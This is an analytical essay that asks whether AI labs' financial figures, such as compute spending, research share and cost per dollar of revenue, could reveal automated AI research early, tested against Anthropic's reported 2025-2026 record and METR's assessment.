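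If OpenAI's power figures include cooling, they probably include it every year, so overlooking this has little effect on estimated growth. Rounding can distort the growth estimate more, because an error of the same size is a different share of each year's figure. An error of 50 megawatts is 8% of the 2024 figure but under 3% of the 2025 one.

Rapid growth can also stop an error from cancelling out when two estimates are compared over time. Suppose an analyst wrongly counts $0.5 billion of free users' compute as research, out of a total of $6.8 billion, which makes the research share seven points too high. If the total triples and free use stays the same, the error shrinks to about two points. A true ten-point rise in the research share would look like a rise of only five.

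Changing methods between estimates makes the comparison less reliable, because the errors may be unrelated. Anthropic's prospectus put customers' share of compute at less than a third for the first half of 2026, compared with 40% in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The apparent fall of at least six points could easily be an artefact of the change in method, because Anthropic's figure is the company's own allocation and Epoch AI's comes from a gross margin in a news report.

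Two methods can also give similar estimates of compute at one date but different estimates of its growth. Epoch AI's power-based and spending-based estimates of OpenAI's compute differ by only 6% for the end of 2025. For the end of 2024, they are 384,000 H100-equivalents using power and 506,000 using spending. Estimated growth in 2025 is therefore 4.5-fold using power and 3.2-fold using spending.

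Sometimes a company reports how much its compute costs rose in each category, which is enough to calculate research's share of the increase without knowing the level in either year. According to Epoch AI's description of SpaceX's prospectus, "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion in research and by $412 million in cost of revenue, so research accounted for 78% of the increase. But SpaceX separately listed a $1.673 billion increase in GPU depreciation. Research's share of the combined increase could be anywhere from 41% to 88%, depending on how much of that added depreciation was for research.

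Apart from the size of its errors, the DeepMind estimate is limited because Epoch AI sets DeepMind's share of Google's non-cloud compute, 57%, by judgement rather than calculating it. If Google moved chips from Search to DeepMind's research, its chip purchases and the half that serves Google Cloud would stay the same. An analyst with no other evidence would enter 57% again and report no change, however large the shift.

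Moving chips from Google Cloud to DeepMind would be more likely to show up. Google had more cloud orders than it could fill, so the move would reduce sales, and Ashkenazi might give a lower figure for the cloud share. But Ashkenazi's phrases "around half" and "just over half" are imprecise enough to hide a change of several percentage points. Ashkenazi also told the March conference that Alphabet tracks demand very frequently and values being able to move its TPUs where they are needed, so the split could change well before anyone asks about it again.

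## AI agents doing research inside the company

Even a perfect estimate of how a lab splits its compute between customers and research wouldn't show whether people or agents direct the research. A lab could keep research at 50% of its compute all year while agents took over most of the experiments. An outsider would need a figure for the agents' share to notice this. Anthropic published a figure close to this in September 2026, but readers can easily confuse it with other measures of how a lab uses its own models.

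### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Research compute is the compute a lab uses to develop models, including experiments, training runs and the model use that supports them. Internal inference is the lab's use of its own models for its own work, in research or any other department. AI-driven research compute is the part of research compute directed by agents rather than people.

These quantities overlap. When an agent reasons about which experiment to run, its chip time counts toward all three. If it then trains a small model to test its idea, that training run counts as AI-driven research compute but not as inference. A company lawyer who asks a model to check a contract adds only to internal inference.

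The hypothetical lab spends $6 billion a year on research compute. It spends at least $1.5 billion on internal inference, including $0.5 billion for research agents and $1 billion for models that generate training data. If the agents also direct $0.5 billion of experiments, and people direct everything else, AI-driven research compute is $1 billion.

Any of the three can rise while the others stay flat:

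| What the lab does | What rises | Why the others stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a training run that people planned twice as long | Research compute | Agents direct no more work, and staff use the models no more than before |
| Gives its models to the sales and legal teams | Internal inference | None of the extra use is research |
| Lets agents choose experiments that they previously only coded and ran | AI-driven research compute | The lab runs the same number of experiments, and choosing them takes little extra inference |

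The last case is the one that matters most for automated research, and neither research compute nor internal inference would reveal it.

### What Anthropic measured

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, for work done without AI, to AL5, for work AI does alone. At AL3, AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it leads, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

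Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic sampled internal records from July, including work logs and Slack messages. It extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

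An AI company's own model may grade its own work too generously. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, writes that outsiders would need a third party or another company's model to check the grading, and a common method to compare labs. A steady bias would distort the index's trend less than its level, and modest grading errors are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But the scale moves in steps, so if many tasks were just below AL4 in February and just above it in August, the index would have jumped even though the work had changed only a little.

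The measured level of automation also depends heavily on how automation is defined. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That is about three times the share of research work that Claude led in August. The gap exists because an engineer can have Claude write all the code and still decide what to build.

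The 26% is also a share of work, so the share of compute that Claude directs could be much smaller or larger. Correcting an evaluation script and launching a large experiment are both research tasks, but the experiment may use thousands of times more chip-hours.

### The disputed 12%

Anthropic separately estimated that about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家, this estimate is conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as compute for safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous use. Anthropic also said that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute is a poor measure of overall effort.

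Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the AI-driven share of Anthropic's research compute. IT之家 and Park describe it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. Their reading is probably right, since they agree with each other and describe the measurements in much more detail.

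On that reading, the two percentages give only an upper limit on how much research compute agents directed. Suppose agents directed a fraction *a* of research compute. Their safety work then used 12% × *a* of the total, which can't exceed the 6% that all safety research used. So *a* is at most 50%, or about 57% allowing for rounding in both percentages.

The exact value depends on how much of the compute that people directed went to safety:

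| Safety share of people-directed research compute | AI-driven share of research compute |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 3% | 33% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 5.2% | 12% |

An AI-driven share of 12% is therefore possible on either reading, but so is one almost three times as high.

The AI-driven share of research compute also depends on which week is measured. Suppose agents direct $50 million of research compute in a typical week and people direct $350 million, so the share is 12.5%. If a final training run that people planned adds $200 million the following week, the share falls to 8.3%, even though the agents direct as much compute as before. An average over several months would be much more informative.

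Anthropic says it tracks compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process," as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. A supplier's invoices or a power meter can confirm the total, but the AI-driven share is much less verifiable because someone has to decide whether a person or an agent directed each job. Park suggests that a lab publish its category definitions and let outsiders rerun its classifier on a random sample of jobs.

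### What agents cost

One research project gives a rough idea of what agents cost. In April 2026, Anthropic described assigning a group of Claude agents to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

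That comes to $22.50 per agent-hour. If the two researchers each cost $500,000 a year, their week cost about $19,000, almost the same as the agents' compute. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Park. If each cost $22.50 an hour around the clock, they would cost about $1.5 billion a quarter, or 15% of Anthropic's compute bill for July to September. This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Many of the agents were probably doing cheaper work than training models, and the estimate leaves out Anthropic's other platforms. But it suggests that internal use of Claude has become a significant expense.

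More direct figures on internal use are attributed to Anthropic's prospectus but are unconfirmed. Measured at list prices, internal use reportedly grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, equivalent to doubling every month. Its monthly cost has reportedly exceeded the company's cash payroll since April. Anthropic's total compute bill only tripled between the first quarter and the third, so if the growth figure is right, the main accounts would have shown almost none of that growth.

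### Three prices for the same work

A figure for internal use also means little unless the reader knows how the company valued that use. The company could value it at the list price a customer would pay, at what it spends on rent, depreciation and power for the chips, or at the revenue it could have earned by using those chips for customers instead.

Suppose a lab's staff and agents use its models for a quarter, and the compute for that use costs $0.4 billion. Customers pay $3 for every dollar of compute that serves them, so the lab could have earned $1.2 billion by using the same compute to serve customers. If customers get an average discount of 20%, that usage would cost $1.5 billion at list price.

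| Basis | Value | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $1.5 billion | Nowhere, though the company may mention it elsewhere in a filing |
| Cost of the chips | $0.4 billion | In the expense lines of the departments that use the models |
| Revenue forgone | Up to $1.2 billion | Nowhere, but revenue is lower than it could have been |

A company can't earn revenue by selling to itself, so its accounts don't record internal use of its models at list price. The company also partly controls that price. If staff switch to a new model that costs five times as much per word, the value of internal use at list prices rises fivefold even if the amount of text read and written stays the same. A 250-fold rise in that value could therefore combine a 50-fold increase in use with a fivefold increase in price.

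When a lab uses its own agents for research, the only real expense is the cost of the chips, and even that may not grow with use. A lab that rents chips under a fixed contract pays for them whether or not they are busy. If its agents work at night, when customers send fewer requests, the lab gets more research done for the same total bill. Its accountants may then assign more of the bill to research and less to serving customers, which would raise both research expense and gross profit, but neither figure changes if they divide costs by headcount.

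Revenue forgone is the measure closest to the economic cost of internal use, but it depends on demand. It is zero if the chips would have been idle, and it can be several times the cost of the chips if customers want more than the lab can supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text models process, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Internal use was therefore probably costing labs a lot of sales.

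Lost sales would show up only indirectly, for instance as a rise in compute spending relative to revenue. Higher chip prices also raise this ratio, and they explain at least part of its rise at Anthropic in the third quarter.

Whether internal use is valued at list price or at the cost of the chips has less effect on timing when use is growing this fast. In the example above, the list price is 3.75 times the chip cost. If internal use doubles every month, its chip cost reaches any given level about two months after its list price does. A claim that internal use costs more than payroll is therefore fairly informative under either valuation. It is less informative for a company whose internal use doubles once a year, because the gap would then be almost two years.

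### Doubling the agents' share without changing the totals

Now take a lab that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute, roughly what Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026, and suppose that half of it goes to research. If agents direct 12% of research compute, AI-driven research compute is $0.6 billion. The lab then doubles it to $1.2 billion. The extra $0.6 billion can replace experiments that people direct, come from new compute, or come from compute that was serving customers (all figures are in billions of dollars per quarter):

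| | Before | Replaces people's experiments | Added on top | Taken from customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that agents direct | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Research that people direct | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| All research compute | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Compute for customers | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Total compute | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |

If experiments run by agents replace those run by people, no reported total changes, because the lab records both on the same expense line. Total pay for researchers might eventually grow more slowly because the lab needs fewer people to run experiments, but only if it doesn't give its researchers other work.

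If the lab adds the agents' experiments to its existing research, its research compute rises by 12% and its total compute by 6%. These increases would appear in the accounts, but at Anthropic's growth rate either would happen within about a month anyway.

If the lab takes the compute from customers, research rises from 50% to 56% of total compute. An analyst whose estimates were as uncertain as Epoch AI's for DeepMind, with errors unrelated to one another, would detect a six-point shift only about 11% of the time. The loss of sales might be easier to see. At $3 of revenue per dollar of compute, the lab would lose up to $1.8 billion of its $15 billion in quarterly revenue. The loss would probably be smaller, because a sensible lab would turn away its least profitable customers first. Rapid growth in other sales could also hide it.

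The third step of the hypothesis was that shifting compute toward research changes a number the company reports. That may be true when the compute is shifted from customers to research, but automation can also advance when compute is shifted *within* research, which does not change the reported totals.

Flat research spending is therefore not evidence that a lab has stopped automating. Rising spending is weak evidence that it is automating faster, because the lab may be expanding the research that people direct.

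Anthropic says its staff use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, which is some evidence that part of agents' work adds to what people do instead of replacing it. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But fixing code takes relatively little compute. Large experiments compete for the same chips, so agents that run them are more likely to displace people's work.

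### Whether productive agents would draw in more compute

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. On this view, experiments run by agents may at first replace those run by people, but if the agents succeed, the lab's spending on compute should eventually rise.

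Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

**Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. The return on an extra chip also rises by 46%. If the lab then doubles its research compute, the return on an extra chip falls to its original level and progress reaches twice its original rate.

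The result doesn't depend on those exponents. In the formula from the first section, 1% more labour raises the return on compute by *s*/σ percent. When doubling both inputs doubles output, 1% more compute lowers the return by the same amount. If labour and compute grow at the same rate, and chip prices and the value of faster progress don't change, the two effects cancel for any value of σ.

At the lab with $5 billion of quarterly research compute, a 50% gain in effective labour would therefore justify spending $7.5 billion. This increase is much larger than the 12% in the example, and it would be visible in total compute cost even if the lab never reported its split. Anthropic's account of research supports this reasoning. Anthropic writes that progress at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly.

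Tadepalli is probably right about the direction, but a lab may take a long time to respond fully. If AI doubled effective labour, the lab would want $10 billion of research compute, which is its entire supply. It would have to drop all its customers, pay high prices for short-term capacity or wait a year or more for chips from new contracts. Until then, the lab could most easily use agents more by giving them a larger share of its existing research compute. Financial reports would therefore be least informative when agents first became useful enough to take over research.

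The size of the response is also uncertain, because estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that so much is needed, and guesses that making research labour about five times faster would be enough. If Anthropic is right, extra research labour adds much less to progress than Redwood's guess implies, and the lab has less reason to buy more chips for it.

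Agents can also help a lab do more research with each chip. Anthropic tests every new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. If agents made real experiments even twice as fast, a lab could run twice as many without buying more compute.

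If experiments need less compute, the lab could want more chips or fewer. A 1% gain in efficiency changes the return on a chip by 1 − *s*/σ percent. With Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for *s*, the return rises if σ is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. When σ is low, the lab runs short of good ideas before it runs short of chips, so part of the efficiency gain reduces its need for compute. Published estimates of σ range from about zero to well above one, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

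Even a full response would be hard to tell apart from ordinary growth, which at Anthropic's rate adds 50% in three and a half months. To distinguish the two, an outsider would have to know how much the lab would have spent without the agents. Some relevant evidence comes from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the company's recent acceleration. But Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used to test new ideas, which a lab can expand without making its training runs grow any faster.

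## Testing the signals against Anthropic's record in 2025 and 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic puts the speed-up in the company's progress at around October 2025. If financial reports provide warning of automated research, something in Anthropic's accounts should have changed around that time in a way it hadn't before.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

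The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and other reasonable assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Most of the team settled on "around twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and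 said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. So the AI-driven part probably took hold some time in 2026, although nobody outside Anthropic can date it well. Most of that part seems to come from people working with AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

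Anthropic had described the acceleration more cautiously. In the public version of its August risk report, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements in its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

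METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the related test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the test. If the July models met it, Anthropic's statement to investors on 2 November that it "may imminently" meet it was at least 110 days late.

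### The accounts over the same months

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes several quarterly figures from Anthropic's prospectus. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026 it spent $0.48. His growth rates and half-year totals, together with figures from earlier sections, allow rough estimates for most of the other periods:

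| Period | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.4 billion | About $1.76 |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4 billion | About $4.5 billion | About $1.30 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | About $0.70 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
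| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $9.9 billion | About $0.59 |

Anthropic gave the third-quarter revenue figure at an investor day. Sacra calculates that compute was 58% of revenue that quarter, so the last ratio is accurate to within about a cent.

A lab that moves compute toward research should spend more on compute for each dollar it earns, other things equal. Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue fell by four fifths while research was speeding up, because revenue grew much faster than compute spending. Anyone relying on this ratio would have concluded that Anthropic was turning from a research lab into an ordinary software business. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 would have strengthened that impression.

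Research intensity was misleading in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 89% of its $4.6 billion in revenue. In the first half of 2026, most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill went to research, so research compute was between 27% and 55% of revenue. But spending on research compute ran at at least twice its 2025 rate. Including researchers' pay would raise the percentages, but pay would have had to grow enormously to reverse the fall.

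Total compute cost at least moved in the expected direction. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, compared with threefold at OpenAI (You). But a signal should also change when the event happens, and the growth rate of Anthropic's compute bill did not visibly change in October 2025. The bill grew from $0.94 billion to about $2.1 billion between the first and third quarters of 2025, a rate of nearly fivefold a year, and grew nearly fivefold again over the next four quarters.

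The bill grew faster each quarter, rising by roughly 40% in the first quarter of 2026, about two thirds in the second and about three quarters in the third. This timing fits METR's view that AI became the main cause of the acceleration during 2026, but it also fits two simpler explanations. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, so it needed more chips for customers, and in the third quarter it paid high prices for short-term capacity.

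Those prices could account for the whole rise in compute cost per dollar of revenue. At the second quarter's ratio, revenue of $16.8 billion would have required $8.1 billion of compute, $1.8 billion less than Anthropic spent. About $5.0 billion of the spending was on short-term contracts. If these cost 58% more than the same capacity on long-term contracts, the premium would explain the full $1.8 billion difference. Anthropic said that short-term contracts cost much more but didn't give a figure. If the premium was larger than 58%, Anthropic used less compute per dollar of revenue than in the second quarter.

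Research's share of compute may have risen slightly, from 60% in 2025 to perhaps two thirds in the first half of 2026, but the two estimates used different methods, which could explain the apparent rise.

Among the financial series, purchase commitments are the strongest candidate for an early warning signal, because they grew faster than the compute bill while research was accelerating. But sales grew almost as fast as the commitments.

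### When outsiders could have known

The table below shows when the main changes inside Anthropic occurred and when each first became public. Each delay is counted from the end of the period in which the change occurred.

| Change | When it happened | First public | Channel | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress speeds up | October 2025 | Late September 2026, as an estimate of at least 1.5 times | Voluntary report | About 330 days |
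| The same change, assessed by outsiders | October 2025 | 5 November 2026 | Independent assessment | 370 days |
| Code per engineer reaches 2.5 times its old level | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4 June 2026 | Voluntary report | 155 days |
| Code per engineer reaches 5.8 times its old level | First quarter of 2026 | 4 June 2026 | Voluntary report | 65 days |
| Compute falls to $0.48 per dollar of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | 26 October 2026 | Filing, after partial leaks | 118 days |
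| Models plausibly cross an early warning threshold | By 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Independent assessment | 113 days |
| Claude leads 26% of research work | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | Voluntary report | 17 days |
| Compute bill reaches $9.9 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Filing | 33 days |

The September estimate comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model to describe its abilities and risks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites that estimate and a later one of about 1.7. Anthropic had acknowledged some acceleration earlier. In April it wrote that AI's effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling in the pace of progress.

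Part of the 370-day delay was unavoidable, because a change in a trend is hard to distinguish from a single good model until several more models have appeared. Outsiders also had fewer data points than Anthropic, because some of the models that extended the trend were never released. Mowshowitz notes that one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after, could explain the data from the public models alone. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

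The filings were fairly quick, but quicker ones wouldn't have helped. If Anthropic had been a listed company throughout, its accounts for the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been due by the end of March 2026, two months before its June report on coding. A careful reader would have seen compute cost fall from about $2.00 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about $1.30 in the second, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

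The June report, which Futunn dates to 4 June, was more useful. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." In July, Kwa (2026) worked out what the figure implied for research, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his note.

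Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. In the simplest model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

Kwa then applies Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for research labour and 0.45 for research compute. With compute held constant, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. METR, with access to internal data, estimated a similar speedup four months later.

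The agreement is partly luck. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and a plausible correction for this lowers the researchers' gain to between 1.84 and 2.08, which would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. Kwa measured AI's effect through labour, whereas METR's 1.9 includes every cause. People with the same public information also reached very different views. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Even so, one voluntarily disclosed figure about coding came far closer than anything in the accounts.

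Voluntary reports can also mislead, because the company chooses the argument as well as the data. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, and it missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration.

### How much credit belongs to compute

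METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not the compute used for experiments. On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that counting the growth in experiments lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

If chip prices stay constant, research compute should grow by the same factor *K* as AI-assisted labour, so progress speeds up by *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. In proportional terms, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI labour and 36% for the additional compute. The other 20% still has other causes.

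For a doubling of progress, METR's 80% corresponds to a speedup of 2^0.8, or 1.74 times. If labour and research compute both grow by a factor of 1.74, labour contributes a factor of 1.36 and compute a factor of 1.28. Other causes contribute a factor of 1.15, and the three multiply to 2. If research compute had not responded, AI would have had to make labour 2.74 times as productive to have the same effect.

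The split depends on the exponents and on how far the lab adjusts:

| Assumption | AI labour | Extra research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute does not respond to AI | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| The lab makes half the full adjustment | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Full adjustment, labour exponent 0.55 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Full adjustment, labour exponent 0.28 | 22% | 58% | 20% |

The last row uses the cost shares at Z.ai, the Chinese lab, where staff accounted for 28% of spending on staff and research compute. If labs spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be close to its share of cost. Tadepalli argues similarly against the idea that a much higher exponent for labour could rescue METR's figure. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says that doing so would take a ratio of about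 90 to 10.

Tadepalli also cites the staff that METR interviewed. One said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that researchers are no longer held back by code, only by ideas and compute. These remarks suggest that Anthropic runs more experiments than before, which takes more chips unless each experiment now needs less compute. Brinsa quotes a third researcher, who thought the biggest factor was probably hiring, which is neither AI nor compute.

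The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant. A lab gets extra research compute by renting more chips or by taking them from customers, and both become more expensive as it takes more. Suppose the price of an additional chip-hour is proportional to research compute raised to the power γ. Labour's share of the combined gain from labour and compute is then (0.55 + γ) ÷ (1 + γ). This share is 55% when γ is zero and reaches 80% when γ is 1.25, where each doubling of research compute multiplies the price of an additional chip-hour by about 2.4. Barlark gives roughly the same threshold, and adds that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the price quadruples.

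Anthropic's accounts contain some evidence on whether compute gets more expensive as a company buys more. If its short-term contracts in the third quarter cost 58% more than long-term ones, Anthropic paid that premium to expand its compute by about 45% from the previous quarter. The ratio of the premium to the expansion is almost exactly the slope at which labour gets 80%. The premium is hypothetical, and prices probably rise much more steeply in a three-month rush than over a year of planning. But Tadepalli's assumption of a flat price looks wrong for at least part of 2026.

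Another possible reply is that Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips. But labour would get 80% of the combined gain only if the lab had made less than a third of the full adjustment. Tadepalli finds it very hard to believe that the adjustment was still so incomplete a year after the acceleration began, since frontier labs think about compute allocation constantly.

Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct, though rough, check. Cotra notes that ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs growing labour and compute just to keep progressing at the same pace. Only research compute above its previous growth path can therefore explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's full adjustment would put research compute at about 1.74 times its level on that path. Yet Anthropic's total compute bill grew at about the same annual rate before and after October 2025. If research's share of the bill rose from 60%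 to two thirds, research compute would be only 1.11 times its level on that path, enough to speed up progress by about 5%.

That doesn't refute the argument, because the research line includes both experiments and final training runs. If training fell from half of research compute to a quarter, experiments would have had 50% more compute, or about 67% more counting the rise in research's share. Without AI's help, Anthropic might also have bought far fewer chips, in which case staying on the old path was itself the response to AI. Anthropic's published totals are consistent with either a large or a small role for research compute. A planned check of how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety might have added some detail, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it midway through METR's assessment.

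METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If AI disappeared from Anthropic and the company then cut its research compute to match, it would lose both the labour and compute effects, and METR's 80% could be right. If AI disappeared but the additional chips stayed, the company would lose only the labour effect, and Tadepalli's 44% would be closer. The first comparison is better for asking whether AI set off the acceleration. The second is better for a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute, the policy Tadepalli thinks his result favours.

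Counting additional experiments as compute would also let Anthropic argue that it hasn't crossed its own safety threshold, which requires that the acceleration plausibly come from AI and not from compute. That argument would be hard to win, because AI only has to be a plausible source of the acceleration.

It also changes how much AI seems to be speeding up researchers' work. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important and assumes compute keeps growing at its old rate, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she suggests about ten times. This seems consistent with informal Slack polls in which staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. But if research compute grew in proportion to labour,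 a labour speedup of two to three times would have been enough at the start, and the poll results look much more like exaggeration.

### False alarms

The same signal can miss an acceleration and also give false alarms. For example, a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever a lab spends more on compute than it earns would have been on at Anthropic in early 2025, well before the acceleration, and off by the first quarter of 2026, when AI's contribution to research was growing. The early alarm would have been false because a young lab spends ahead of its revenue whether or not its agents do any research.

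Purchase commitments can rise because investors are willing to provide more money, which lets a lab sign contracts it already wanted but could not previously afford. According to Parekh, Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, out of $141.1 billion in its whole history. Its purchase commitments rose fivefold in the same six months. Epoch AI used Anthropic's expansion to study whether a shortage of finance would limit compute, and concluded that this was unlikely to happen soon.

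Adding several companies' figures together creates a different kind of false alarm. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. The combined rate would have risen even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sped up, because OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, which made Anthropic a larger part of the total. A chart of the industry's compute spending would show the same effect, because Anthropic's spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's.

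SpaceX is the clearest case of a spending surge without comparable evidence of automated research. In 2025, infrastructure and cloud costs in its research expense rose by $1.44 billion. It then put $7.72 billion into AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, about 16 times Anthropic's capital expenditure for the whole first half. Someone who read its prospectus in May and considered only these figures might have thought SpaceX was the lab moving fastest toward automated research.

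But SpaceX was already renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so part of SpaceX's capacity was serving a competitor. The rest may well support research, including large training runs, but SpaceX's accounts don't show whether people or AI systems direct that work. METR has not published an assessment of SpaceX like the one it published of Anthropic.

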